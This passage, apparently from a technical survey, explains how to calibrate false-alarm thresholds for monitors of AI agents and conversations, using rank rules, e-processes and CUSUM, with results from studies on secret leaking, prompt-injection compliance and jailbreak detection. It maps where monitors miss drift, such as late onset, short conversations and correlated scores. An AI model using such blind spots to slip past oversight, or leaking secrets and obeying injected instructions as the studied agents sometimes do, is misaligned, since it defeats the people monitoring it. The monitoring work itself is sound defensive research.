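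Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured false alarm rates per call (one request to the model) and per episode (a whole run) on the same data. In these simulations, an AI agent held a secret, such as an access token, that it was ordered never to share, and a second agent pressed for it over up to 20 rounds. Before each output, a linear probe on the first agent's hidden state scored whether that output would leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of calls in harmless control episodes exceeded it.

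On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. In the 51 episodes where the agent never gave in, it flagged 5.5% of calls, close to the intended rate, but 30 of those episodes (59%) contained at least one flag. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, an episode of the median length, 23 calls, would have a 69% chance of containing at least one flag. Raghav attributes the difference to flags clustering in the same episodes, though unequal episode lengths may also explain some of it.

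The rate that matters depends on what an alarm does. As Raghav points out, if each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, the per-call rate measures the reviewer's workload. If an alarm stops the agent, the operator needs to know how many harmless episodes the alarms will cut short.

Keeping that second number low meant missing most of the leaking episodes. At the original threshold, the probe raised a flag by the time of the first leak in 33 of the 38 leaking episodes, though some of those detections must have been luck, given how many harmless episodes it also flagged. When Raghav raised the threshold until only 2 of the 51 harmless episodes had a flag, the probe caught 10 of the 38. This result is probably optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes themselves. A per-episode threshold set on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of harmless test episodes instead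 of about 5%, presumably because a probe separates its training examples better than new ones.

### Average run length

Control charts usually express false alarms as an average run length, the expected number of readings until the first alarm. When nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the average run length should be long. For independent turns it equals $1/p$, where $p$ is the false alarm rate per turn, so it is 20 turns at a rate of 5% and 400 turns at 0.25%. Gandy and Kvaløy's target of 100 benign readings before the first false alarm was an average run length.

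Average run length suits a production line, where the stream of readings has no natural end and somebody restarts the chart after each alarm. If a factory takes one reading a minute, an average run length of 400 means a false alarm about every seven hours, which a manager can weigh against the cost of an inspection.

With an average run length of 20 turns, 64% of 20-turn conversations raise a false alarm, which is more than the average might suggest. Waiting times are skewed, with half of the first alarms arriving by turn 14 and a few very late ones raising the average.

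The average run length does not determine how many benign conversations are flagged in the first 20 turns. Suppose one monitor has a constant 0.25% chance of a false alarm at every turn. Another raises a false alarm at the first turn in 10% of conversations, because some customers open in an unusual way, and has a 0.225% chance of a false alarm at each turn in the rest. Both have an average run length of 400 turns. Over 20 turns, the first monitor flags 5% of benign conversations and the second flags 14%.

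An operator can still use average run length to estimate total workload by treating all conversations as one stream. At a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per turn, 1,000 benign conversations of 20 turns each would produce about 50 false alarms a day. But a threshold taken from the control-chart literature needs a separate check of its false-alarm rate per conversation, because such thresholds, particularly for CUSUM, are usually chosen to give a target average run length.

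### A threshold from the highest score of each conversation

A conversation raises an alarm at some turn exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. An operator who cares about the per-conversation rate can therefore calibrate directly on the highest scores:

1. Collect benign conversations that played no part in training the detector or estimating its baseline.
2. Compute the per-turn statistic at every turn, for example as a z-score for that turn number.
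3. Keep only the highest value from each conversation.
4. Sort these maxima from highest to lowest.
5. Place the threshold at one of them, chosen by rank so that few enough lie above it.
6. In use, raise an alarm at the first turn whose score is strictly above the threshold.

This accounts for the dependence between turns, because each maximum comes from a real conversation. But the threshold also depends on how long those conversations were, and lengths can change. If half of the shop's conversations last 5 turns and half last 20, an overall false alarm rate of 5% might combine 2% in the short ones with 8% in the long ones. A month with longer conversations would then bring more false alarms even if the model had not changed.

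The remaining choice is the rank. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, use a rule that controls the rate on average. With $n$ maxima in ascending order and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is number

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

With 100 benign conversations and a 5% target, the threshold is the fifth highest of the conversations' maximum scores. A new benign conversation's maximum is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 5/101. This argument requires exchangeability: the old and new conversations must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. A change in the users or the model would break that assumption.

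Huang and colleagues tested the rule on a detector that predicts from the text of an AI agent's steps whether its task will fail. With a target of 10%, the measured false-alarm rate on successful runs ranged from about 7% to 13% across four benchmarks and several versions of the detector. The rates were highest on $\tau^2$-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, where every version exceeded 10%. But those versions all shared the same 718 successful calibration runs and 718 successful test runs, and chance alone would spread the measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points. A rate of 13% is somewhat high, but it doesn't show that the rule failed.

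As with control charts, a rule that gives the right false-alarm rate on average still leaves many operators with a bad threshold. If the threshold is set at the fifth-highest score from 100 benign conversations, about 44% of possible calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate above 5%.

### How many benign conversations a threshold needs

A stricter rule limits the chance of an unlucky calibration set. Let $t^*$ be the score that exactly 5% of all benign conversations exceed. Any threshold below $t^*$ produces too many false alarms. If the operator places the threshold at the highest of $m$ calibration maxima, it falls below $t^*$ only when all $m$ conversations do, which has probability $0.95^m$. For 58 conversations this is 5.1% and for 59 it is 4.8%, so 59 is the smallest number that gives 95% confidence. In general, for a target rate $\alpha$ and an accepted risk $\delta$ of an unlucky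 set,

$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Target per-conversation rate | Independent benign conversations needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same reasoning covers lower ranks. The $r$-th highest maximum is too low as a threshold only if fewer than $r$ of the $m$ conversations exceed $t^*$, which gives the condition

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{m-i}\le\delta.$$

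The operator sets the threshold at the $r$th highest conversation score, using the largest $r$ that keeps the chance of exceeding the target false alarm rate within a chosen limit. With 100 conversations and a 5% target, that chance is 3.7% for the second highest score and 11.8% for the third, so the operator uses the second highest. A rule that only kept the average false alarm rate within 5% would use the fifth highest.

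The minimum sample is a poor place to stop, because the threshold it yields is usually much stricter than the target and so misses more violations:

| Benign conversations | Threshold for a 5% target | True false-alarm rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest maximum | 1.7% |
| 100 | second highest | 2.0% |
| 372 | twelfth highest | 3.2% |

These counts refer to independent conversations, not turns, and ten conversations that one tester based on the same script count as little more than one. Gao notes that this rule requires more than exchangeability, which is enough for the average rule.

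Ties need care when scores can take only a few values. Suppose a detector grades each turn from 1 to 10, and among 100 benign conversations one peaks at 10 and twelve peak at 9. The second highest maximum is 9. An alarm at 9 or above would flag 13 of the 100, while an alarm strictly above 9 would flag one. The strict rule keeps the guarantee, but it gives a lower false-alarm rate than the operator asked for and fewer detections. Huang and colleagues get the same effect by moving the threshold up to the next number the computer can represent.

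With fewer conversations than the minimum, no rank satisfies the condition. The procedures of Gao and of Sadhuka and colleagues, described below, then set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate of zero is therefore not evidence that it works well. The operator should report that the data support no threshold at the chosen rate, then collect more conversations or accept a higher false-alarm rate or lower confidence. For example, 23 benign conversations can support a rate of about 12% at 95% confidence, or 10% at 91% confidence.

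### Four detectors with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao applied the 95%-confidence rule to detectors in four settings and fixed each threshold before computing results on the test data. Models Under Pressure consists of user inputs, some of them high-stakes. In the LASR setting, the detector predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. AgentDojo places instructions from an attacker in the data that an agent reads, and the detector predicts whether the agent will carry them out. ST-WebAgentBench has an agent operate a customer-management website, and the detector predicts whether it will fail its task. The figures below are for probes on hidden states alone:

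| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | Threshold meant for 5%: false alarms, detection | Threshold meant for 10%: false alarms, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | none set | none set |

Gao had required 80% detection at both thresholds, and no detector reached it. The hidden states still improved detection. On Models Under Pressure, a detector based on text alone caught 38% of positive cases at the 5% threshold, and adding the probe raised this to 64%. On LASR, the same addition raised detection from 61% to 72%.

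The shortfalls had different causes. The Models Under Pressure detector was calibrated on 69 benign inputs. With so few, only the highest score qualifies as a 5% threshold, so the detector operated at a false-alarm rate of 1% and missed some cases because the calibration set was small. LASR had plenty of calibration data, but the highest scores among benign requests overlapped with the scores of requests the model went on to refuse. A looser 5% threshold without the confidence margin raised detection only to 75%. Some LASR test requests had appeared in the training data, but the results were about the same on the 762 that had not.

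AUROC may reveal little about how a detector performs at a particular threshold. In a further experiment on LASR, Gao retrained the detector to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a version aimed at 5% made detection worse, so the experiment shows only that AUROC and performance at a given threshold can move in opposite directions.

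AgentDojo comes closest to the problem of repeated turns, although its unit is ten separate attempts at the same task rather than ten turns of one conversation. A false alarm means that at least one safe attempt among the ten scored above the threshold. A probe on the average hidden state over the whole request reached an AUROC of 0.92 when Gao counted single attempts, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. With a newly calibrated 5% threshold, the text-based detector caught 5 of 14 tasks with one attempt per task and 2 of 38 with ten. These counts are small, and the tasks that qualify change with the number of attempts, but a detection rate for single attempts can't be used as the rate for ten.

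The AgentDojo threshold meant to flag 10% of benign tasks flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, which apparently shifted the scores. The small size of the calibration set is an unlikely explanation, because Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur about 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same distribution. The text-based detector flagged 20%, so the problem was not specific to hidden states. An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. At the 5% threshold, the text-based detector flagged 2.7% of benign tasks overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging application Slack.

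Runs based on the same task template in ST-WebAgentBench resemble one another, so the independent unit is the template. The calibration set had 23 benign templates, but a 10% threshold needs 29 and a 5% threshold needs 59. Gao therefore set neither, even though the AUROC was 0.87 and the test data had more than two thousand scored actions.

### One threshold for every turn

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this kind of calibration on actual conversations. Their score $s_t$ estimates safety, so low values are suspicious, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step where $s_t$ falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The same $\lambda$ applies at every step. To control the false-alarm rate on average, they choose the largest $\lambda$ with

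$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\epsilon,$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of the $n$ safe calibration sequences that $\lambda$ would flag and $\epsilon$ is the target. The second term counts the next conversation as if it were a false alarm. With 100 safe sequences and a target of 5%, at most four may be flagged, which is the same threshold that Huang and colleagues' rule would give. A stricter version replaces $\hat R(\lambda)$ with an upper confidence bound and holds for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets. Both versions need labelled sequences from the same distribution as the conversations the monitor will see.

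The conversations came from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, in which people tried over several turns to get harmful answers out of a model and rated their success. The signal came from the text. At each turn, the safety classifier Llama Guard read the conversation so far and gave a probability that it was safe. The false-alarm rate stayed within its target for every monitor tested, but the detection rate never reached 80%. On a dataset of single exchanges, with a classifier trained specifically to detect harm while a reply is being written, detection was close to 100%. Calibration kept false alarms down in both cases, but detection depended on the quality of the signal.

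One of their experiments did use an internal signal. A small Mistral model solved mathematics problems step by step, and the monitor used the lowest log-probability the model assigned to any token in each step, which takes almost no extra compute. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, this monitor caught around half of the wrong solutions, whereas a separate model trained to grade each step caught more than 90%.

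Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold ignores any way the score depends on the step number. Computing z-scores separately for each turn number removes most of that dependence, but the guarantee holds exactly only if the means and spreads come from different conversations than the maxima.

### Evidence as a fair bet

A sequential test accumulates evidence from every turn. It is easiest to understand as a bet in which the monitor starts with a stake of 1. At each turn, the monitor multiplies the stake by the probability of the new score if the conversation contains a violation, divided by the probability of that score if the conversation is benign.

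Suppose a high score occurs at 10% of benign turns and at 40% of turns in conversations with a violation. A high score then multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a low score by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. In a benign conversation the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair and the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average. Now let the monitor raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20:

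1. Stop betting as soon as the stake reaches 20, or at the end of the conversation if it never does.
2. No stopping rule can make a fair bet profitable, so the average final stake over benign conversations is still 1.
3. If a share $q$ of benign conversations reach 20, they contribute at least $20q$ to that average, and the others can't subtract anything because a stake is never negative.
4. Hence $20q\le1$, and $q$ is at most 5%.

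This is Ville's inequality. For a stake $M_t$ that is never negative, starts at 1 and follows a fair bet in benign conversations,

$$\Pr\!\left(M_t\ge\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\text{ at some turn}\right)\le\alpha.$$

It holds for conversations of any length and requires neither independent turns nor a calibration set, but the two probabilities must be correct, including in how they account for each score's dependence on earlier ones. Statisticians call such a stake a test martingale, and an e-process is any running quantity that never exceeds a test martingale.

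The example also shows that the method is slower to detect drift that starts late. Three high scores in a row at the start bring the stake to 64 and raise an alarm. After seven ordinary turns, the stake has shrunk to 0.06, and it takes five high scores in a row to reach 20. CUSUM avoids this delay by not letting its total fall below zero.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, built a monitor for AI agents on this principle. The scores come from a verifier, a separate model that judges after each step whether the agent is on course for a correct answer, so the signal is the agent's visible work and not its internal state. Nobody knows the two probabilities in practice. At each step $t$, a logistic regression therefore estimates from all scores so far the probability $\hat g_t$ that the run will succeed, and the stake becomes

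$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the overall share of successful runs. Since the regression sees the whole history, it could in principle learn that failures tend to show up late.

An estimated stake is no longer an exactly fair bet, so Ville's threshold of $1/\alpha$ may fail. Sadhuka and colleagues instead take the highest $\hat M_t$ of each successful run in a separate part of the calibration data and set the threshold by ranking these maxima, with the same confidence rule that Gao uses. This requires independent successful runs from the distribution the monitor will face, but it doesn't require accurate estimates, because bad estimates reduce detection without affecting false alarms.

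The experiments covered six datasets of mathematics problems and factual questions. On HotpotQA, which has questions that require combining several facts, the results at a target of 40% were:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Ville's threshold, randomised at the last step | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score with a threshold set by rank | 12% | 36% |

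The pattern was similar at targets other than 40%, which no operator would accept. E-valuator stayed within its target on all six datasets, while the randomised version of Ville's threshold exceeded it on four. Schirmer and colleagues also found that the plain $1/\alpha$ threshold produced more false alarms than its 5% and 10% targets allowed for the Mistral model. So the threshold needs calibration data when the probabilities are estimated.

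The raw score failed because a probability of success is not a false-alarm rate, even when it is perfectly calibrated. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, 99% of runs score 0.005, 1% score 0.5, and both scores are accurate. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 of the low-scoring runs and 500 of the high-scoring runs succeed. An alarm at scores below 0.01 flags 495 of these 995 successful runs, so a threshold of 1% produces a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

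The two groups disagree about whether betting improves on a simple threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a rank-based threshold on the raw score detected fewer failures and usually detected them later. On the MATH dataset at a 30% target, E-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to stop a failing run, and every alternative took at least 6.8. (They call this the average run length, but it measures detection delay because these runs are failing.) Schirmer and colleagues found that the simple threshold was competitive at detecting failures and raised the alarm earlier. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure delay. Schirmer and colleagues express delay as a fraction of each run's length and average it only over the failures that a monitor caught, so a method that also catches difficult failures near the end looks slower. The two studies also used different verifiers and agents.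 Neither result shows which method works better for an internal per-turn statistic, but an operator with a few hundred labelled conversations could try both on the same data.

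## Adding up evidence over turns with CUSUM

CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the same kind of evidence as the betting monitor but avoids that monitor's delay when drift starts late. It is meant for drift that lasts several turns but is too small to stand out at any one of them.

### From a likelihood ratio to a running total

Suppose the per-turn statistic $x_t$ has probability density $f_0$ in benign turns and $f_1$ once drift has begun. The evidence from one turn is the log-likelihood ratio

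$$\ell_t=\log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)},$$

which is positive when the reading is more probable under drift. If drift began at turn $j$, the total evidence for it by turn $t$ is $\ell_j+\dots+\ell_t$. The monitor doesn't know $j$. As Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, explain, CUSUM therefore takes the largest of these sums over all possible starting turns:

$$G_t=\max_{1\le j\le t+1}\ \sum_{i=j}^{t}\ell_i.$$

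The case $j=t+1$ means that drift has not started yet, and its empty sum counts as zero. When a new turn arrives, every non-empty sum changes by the same amount, so the largest stays the largest and the monitor can forget the others:

$$G_{t+1}=\max(0,\ G_t+\ell_{t+1}).$$

The formula becomes simpler for z-scores. If benign readings are normal with mean 0 and spread 1, and drift moves the mean to $\delta$ without changing the spread, then $\ell_t=\delta\,(z_t-\delta/2)$. Dividing by $\delta$ gives the usual form,

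$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-k),\qquad k=\frac{\delta}{2},$$

with $S_0=0$ and an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds the threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is half the shift that the operator wants to catch. A benign turn lowers the total by $k$ on average, and a turn with the intended shift raises it by $k$.

Resetting to zero makes late drift as easy to catch as early drift. In the betting example, after seven ordinary turns, an alarm required five high scores in a row. CUSUM with the same threshold requires three in a row at any point in the conversation. But the 5% limit on false alarms over a conversation of any length no longer holds, because the monitor starts over after every reset. The remaining guarantee is on the average run length, which Wang and Xie show is at least $e^b$ when the alarm goes off at $G_t=b$. In the betting example, that lower limit is only 20 turns.

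Without an allowance, CUSUM raises false alarms much more often. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting jailbreaks, sums the log-odds of a per-turn risk score after subtracting only their benign average. This centres benign turns on zero but doesn't pull the total down, so random fluctuations can carry it up to the threshold. With z-scores and $h=4$, an allowance of zero would give an average run length of about 27 turns between false alarms, compared with 338 for an allowance of 0.5.

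### Ten turns by hand

The scores below are invented. Drift of roughly one spread begins at turn 5, and the monitor uses $k=0.5$ and $h=4$.

| Turn | $z_t$ | $z_t-k$ | $S_t$ | Plain sum of $z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
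| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 8.4 |

At turn 3 the total would be −0.6, so the monitor resets it to zero. It raises the alarm at turn 10, although no single score is above 2.0. The plain sum in the last column also rises, but it would make a poor monitor because, as Bourazas points out, its variance grows with every turn even when nothing is wrong.

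The turn after the CUSUM was last zero is also an estimate of when the drift began. In this example, a reviewer can start reading at turn 5.

### What k and h cost in turns

A higher $h$ makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. For independent, normally distributed readings, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average run length:

$$\mathrm{ARL}_0\approx\frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)}-2k(h+1.166)-1}{2k^2}.$$

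Replacing $k$ with $k-\delta$ in the same formula gives the average detection delay for a shift of $\delta$. When $k=\delta$, the average delay is $(h+1.166)^2$. Delay is the number of drifted turns up to and including the alarm, with the CUSUM total starting at zero. The last row of the table shows a monitor that checks each turn separately and raises an alarm when $z_t$ exceeds 2.8, which gives a per-conversation false-alarm rate of 5% over 20 independent turns.

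| Rule | Turns between false alarms | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=4$ | 338 | 27 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | 938 | 38 | 10.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| CUSUM, $k=1$, $h=2.5$ | 760 | 69 | 13.4 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Single turn, $z>2.8$ | 390 | 93 | 28 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Raising $h$ from 4 to 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms and adds two turns of delay for a shift of one spread. This is because the run length grows exponentially with $h$ while the delay grows in proportion to it. (The approximation is less reliable for the largest shifts, where it gives delays that are a little too short.)

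CUSUM's advantage over the single-turn threshold depends on the size of the shift. For a shift of one spread, CUSUM needs 8 turns and the single-turn rule needs 28, which is longer than the furniture shop's conversations. For a shift of three spreads, both need about two turns. Bourazas notes that a single-turn rule is a CUSUM with $h=0$ and $k$ equal to the threshold. A threshold of 2.8 is therefore the best choice for a shift of 5.6 spreads.

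To compare the two rules at the same alarm rate, we need to convert CUSUM's average run length into a rate per conversation. The total starts at zero, so it is least likely to reach the threshold in the first few turns. If readings are independent, the share of benign 20-turn conversations with an alarm is therefore at most 20 divided by the average run length, or 5.9% for $h=4$. In Bourazas's figures, a run length of 400 needs $h=4.17$. At that threshold, the limit is 5% and the delay for a one-spread shift is 8.7 turns, so CUSUM still has its advantage.

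Smaller shifts still take too long to detect in a short conversation. The best CUSUM for a shift of half a spread has $k=0.25$. At a run length of 338, it needs $h$ of about 6.5 and takes 23 turns on average to detect the shift. A team monitoring 20-turn conversations would have to use a more sensitive statistic or accept more false alarms.

CUSUM is also the wrong tool for a violation that lasts a single turn. If a probe's risk score jumps at turn 15, just before the assistant promises a refund, the evidence has no time to build up. Wang and Xie note that a rule that uses only the current turn can be optimal when the aim is to maximise the probability of detection rather than minimise average delay. Bourazas says practitioners often run both kinds of rule together. Their false alarms then add up, so each rule needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

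### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Much of CUSUM's reputation rests on two theorems. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) introduced the criterion behind both. Among all rules with an average run length of at least $\gamma$, the best is the one with the shortest worst-case average delay. The worst case is taken over every turn at which drift could begin and every sequence of benign readings that could come before it. For CUSUM, it occurs when the total is exactly zero as drift begins, so the delays in the table are already worst-case averages.

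Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, which means that no rule does noticeably better as $\gamma$ becomes very large. In that limit the shortest possible delay is

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D(f_1\Vert f_0)},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(f_1\Vert f_0)$ is the average evidence that one drifted turn provides. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, without requiring $\gamma$ to be large.

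The limiting formula is a poor guide for dialogue. For a shift of one spread, $D$ is 0.5, so at a run length of 338 the formula gives a detection delay of 11.6 turns, but CUSUM takes 8.3. The formula's delay is too long because it leaves out a constant of about three turns. That error matters little for a factory that tolerates one false alarm in a million readings, but it matters a lot in a 20-turn conversation.

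Both theorems assume independent readings, known distributions before and after the change, an abrupt change that lasts, and an endless stream. Dialogue violates all four assumptions. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* makes the same assumptions but uses a milder criterion, the average delay given that no false alarm came first.

### Readings that depend on one another

Turns in a conversation share a user and a topic, so one high reading tends to follow another, and CUSUM counts some of the same evidence more than once. Bourazas gives an example with $k=0.5$ and $h=3.5$, where the average run length should be 200. If each reading carries over half of the previous one's deviation from the mean, the run length drops to 38, which is shorter than two of the shop's conversations. If the readings tend to alternate between high and low, it rises to 743, and the monitor is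 slower to raise an alarm than it needs to be.

The usual remedy is to model the dependence. The operator estimates the carry-over $\phi$ from benign conversations and computes the residual $z_t-\phi z_{t-1}$, the part of each turn's score that the previous turn does not predict. CUSUM then runs on the residuals, rescaled to a spread of 1. This restores the intended run length but also removes part of the drift. After the first drifted turn, a lasting shift of $\delta$ in the score shifts the residual, before rescaling, by only $(1-\phi)\delta$. With $\phi=0.5$ and a run length of 338, the delay for a one-spread shift goes from 8 turns to roughly 18, even with $k$ adjusted for the smaller shift, because correlated turns contain less information than independent ones.

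A more general version of CUSUM replaces $f_0$ and $f_1$ with the conditional densities of each reading given all the earlier ones. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, describes his 1998 result that this version is still asymptotically optimal under some regularity conditions. The operator then has to know the conditional densities, which is harder than estimating a mean and a spread.

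Xu, He and colleagues (2026) treat dependence less carefully in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which uses CUSUM to decide when a reasoning model can stop thinking. After each step the model gives a provisional answer, and the monitor tracks the entropy of that answer, which drops sharply once the model has settled. Stopping at the alarm saved 11.1% of tokens and gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with 59.8% and 58.7% accuracy for two earlier stopping methods. Successive entropies are correlated, and they defend the method by citing a proof that CUSUM-type detectors remain consistent under dependence. Consistency means that the detector will find the change given enough data, but it doesn't guarantee that their threshold, $h=\log\gamma$, will keep the average run length at its nominal value as intended.

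When readings stay correlated over long stretches, even the formula corrected for dependence can predict the detection delay badly. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, ran CUSUM over the tokens of generated texts to find where a hallucination begins. The signal combined text statistics, a check of the text against its source, and the log-probabilities of the generating model. The learned score had a correlation of 0.94 from one token to the next. Among the hallucinations that the detector caught, the measured delay was 11.5 tokens, while the formula for independent readings predicted 5.9 and the asymptotic correction for dependence predicted 126. Itkin attributes this to the detector raising its alarm before the correlation had died away, in a range where neither formula applies. Conversations of 20 turns with a persistent topic are probably in the same range.

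Lasting differences between users are another form of dependence, and modelling the carry-over from turn to turn doesn't remove them. A harmless customer whose readings are always half a spread high looks exactly like drift of half a spread, so the table of delays also shows how soon such a customer triggers a false alarm. With $k=0.5$ and $h=4$, this happens after 27 turns on average instead of 338. Taking the mean from the conversation's own first turns would help, but it brings the problems of a short reference period.

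### Distributions that nobody knows

The benign distribution $f_0$ is estimated from a calibration set, and errors in it can make false alarms much more frequent. In another of Bourazas's examples with a nominal run length of 200, the run length falls to 56 if the true benign mean is a quarter of a spread above the estimate, and to 15 if the true spread is twice the estimate. The theorems also require $f_0$ to be the same at every turn, so a statistic that changes with turn number, such as attention to the system prompt, needs a separate mean for each turn before the summing starts. Even this fails if conversations deteriorate without any trigger. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the long dialogues meant as stable controls also collapsed.

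The operator usually has to guess the drifted distribution $f_1$, which with z-scores means guessing the allowance $k$. A wrong guess slows detection moderately. A CUSUM designed for a shift of two spreads takes 13 turns to catch a shift of one spread, compared with 8 for a CUSUM designed for the smaller shift. The operator can run several CUSUMs with different allowances in parallel, or re-estimate the size of the shift as the conversation continues. Wang and Xie review both kinds of method. Parallel monitors need higher thresholds, and an estimate from three or four drifted turns will be rough.

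*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) takes a more cautious approach. The operator specifies a class of possible benign distributions and a class of possible drifted ones, then builds the CUSUM from the pair that is hardest to tell apart, if such a pair exists. For a dialogue monitor, this could mean combining the highest plausible benign mean with the smallest shift worth catching. The guarantee then covers both classes, but detection is generally slower than with a CUSUM built for the true distributions.

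A wrong model of $f_0$ and $f_1$ hurts detection more when the monitor follows many features at once. Itkin fitted a normal distribution to each of 33 features, ignoring the correlations between them, and ran CUSUM on the likelihood ratio. With thresholds set for 100 tokens between false alarms, this method took 41 tokens to detect a hallucination, while a linear classifier that scored each token separately took 31. A better classifier, also without summing, took 18, and a recurrent network combined with CUSUM took 11.5.

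Itkin attributes 12.9 tokens of the 19.3-token reduction in delay to the better score and 4.5 to the accumulation, with the rest within noise. The delays cover only the hallucinations that each detector caught, and the recurrent network with CUSUM caught 24%. This suggests that an operator with a weak per-turn statistic should improve the statistic before refining the sum.

Itkin also found that when a hallucination began, the spread of the features changed more than their mean. A CUSUM of z-scores is designed to detect changes in the mean. If drift makes a model's internal state more variable without moving its average, the operator can sum squared z-scores instead, with an allowance chosen for a change in variance.

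### Drift that creeps or passes

The theorems assume that the readings jump from $f_0$ to $f_1$ and stay there. Many conversations change gradually. For example, the role-played students of Leins and colleagues lost their symptoms over 28 turns. If the mean rises by a tenth of a spread per turn, a CUSUM with $k=0.5$ gains nothing on average during the first five turns, because the shift hasn't exceeded the allowance. Ignoring random scatter, the total passes 4 at turn 14, when the mean has moved by 1.4 spreads.

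With a smaller $k$, CUSUM responds earlier to a slow rise but needs a higher $h$. An operator can compare such settings using *Package 'spc'* (Knoth, 2024), control-chart software that also calculates run lengths for a drifting mean, though only for independent normal readings. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) extends the theory to readings whose distribution keeps changing after the change begins.

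Drift can also be temporary. In the conversation about the cracked table, the customer talks about her father from turn 8 to turn 10. Suppose this pushes the projection on the Assistant Axis two spreads in the suspicious direction, and it returns to normal at turn 11. With $k=0.5$ the total reaches 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5, so a monitor with $h=4$ raises a false alarm at turn 10. With $h=5$ it doesn't, but the total then falls by only half a spread per turn and is still at 2.0 at turn 15. A harmless detour at that point can cause an alarm with a smaller push than if the total were zero. If benign conversations often contain such detours, the threshold has to be high enough to tolerate them, and lasting drift then takes longer to detect.

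### Conversations that end

Lorden's criterion suits a stream that continues until someone stops it, but a conversation may end before enough evidence has accumulated to raise an alarm. If drift of one spread begins at turn 15 of 20, the total rises by 3 on average over the last six turns, which is below the threshold of $h=4$. So an average delay of 8 turns doesn't mean the monitor catches most drift in a short conversation, and the detection rate has to be measured separately.

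For false alarms, the limit used above, the number of turns divided by the run length, requires independent readings and a correct benign distribution.

The most practical remedy is to calibrate $h$ on whole benign conversations, as for any other score. The operator runs the CUSUM through each conversation from zero, records the highest total it reaches, and sets $h$ by rank among these totals. The baseline, any correction for dependence, and $k$ must come from other conversations. The highest totals already reflect dependence, detours and length, so the operator doesn't need to model them.

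An operator with too few conversations for this can fit a statistical model to them and simulate thousands more. The model has a mean for each turn number, an offset for each customer and a carry-over between turns. Simulating gives a smoother estimate of $h$ but no new information about customers. For example, the simulated conversations won't include a customer who pastes in a long order history if the 30 real ones don't.

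Choosing $h$ this way corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't restore CUSUM's optimality, so another way of combining the turns may detect drift faster at the same false-alarm rate.

### EWMA, Shiryaev–Roberts and e-detectors

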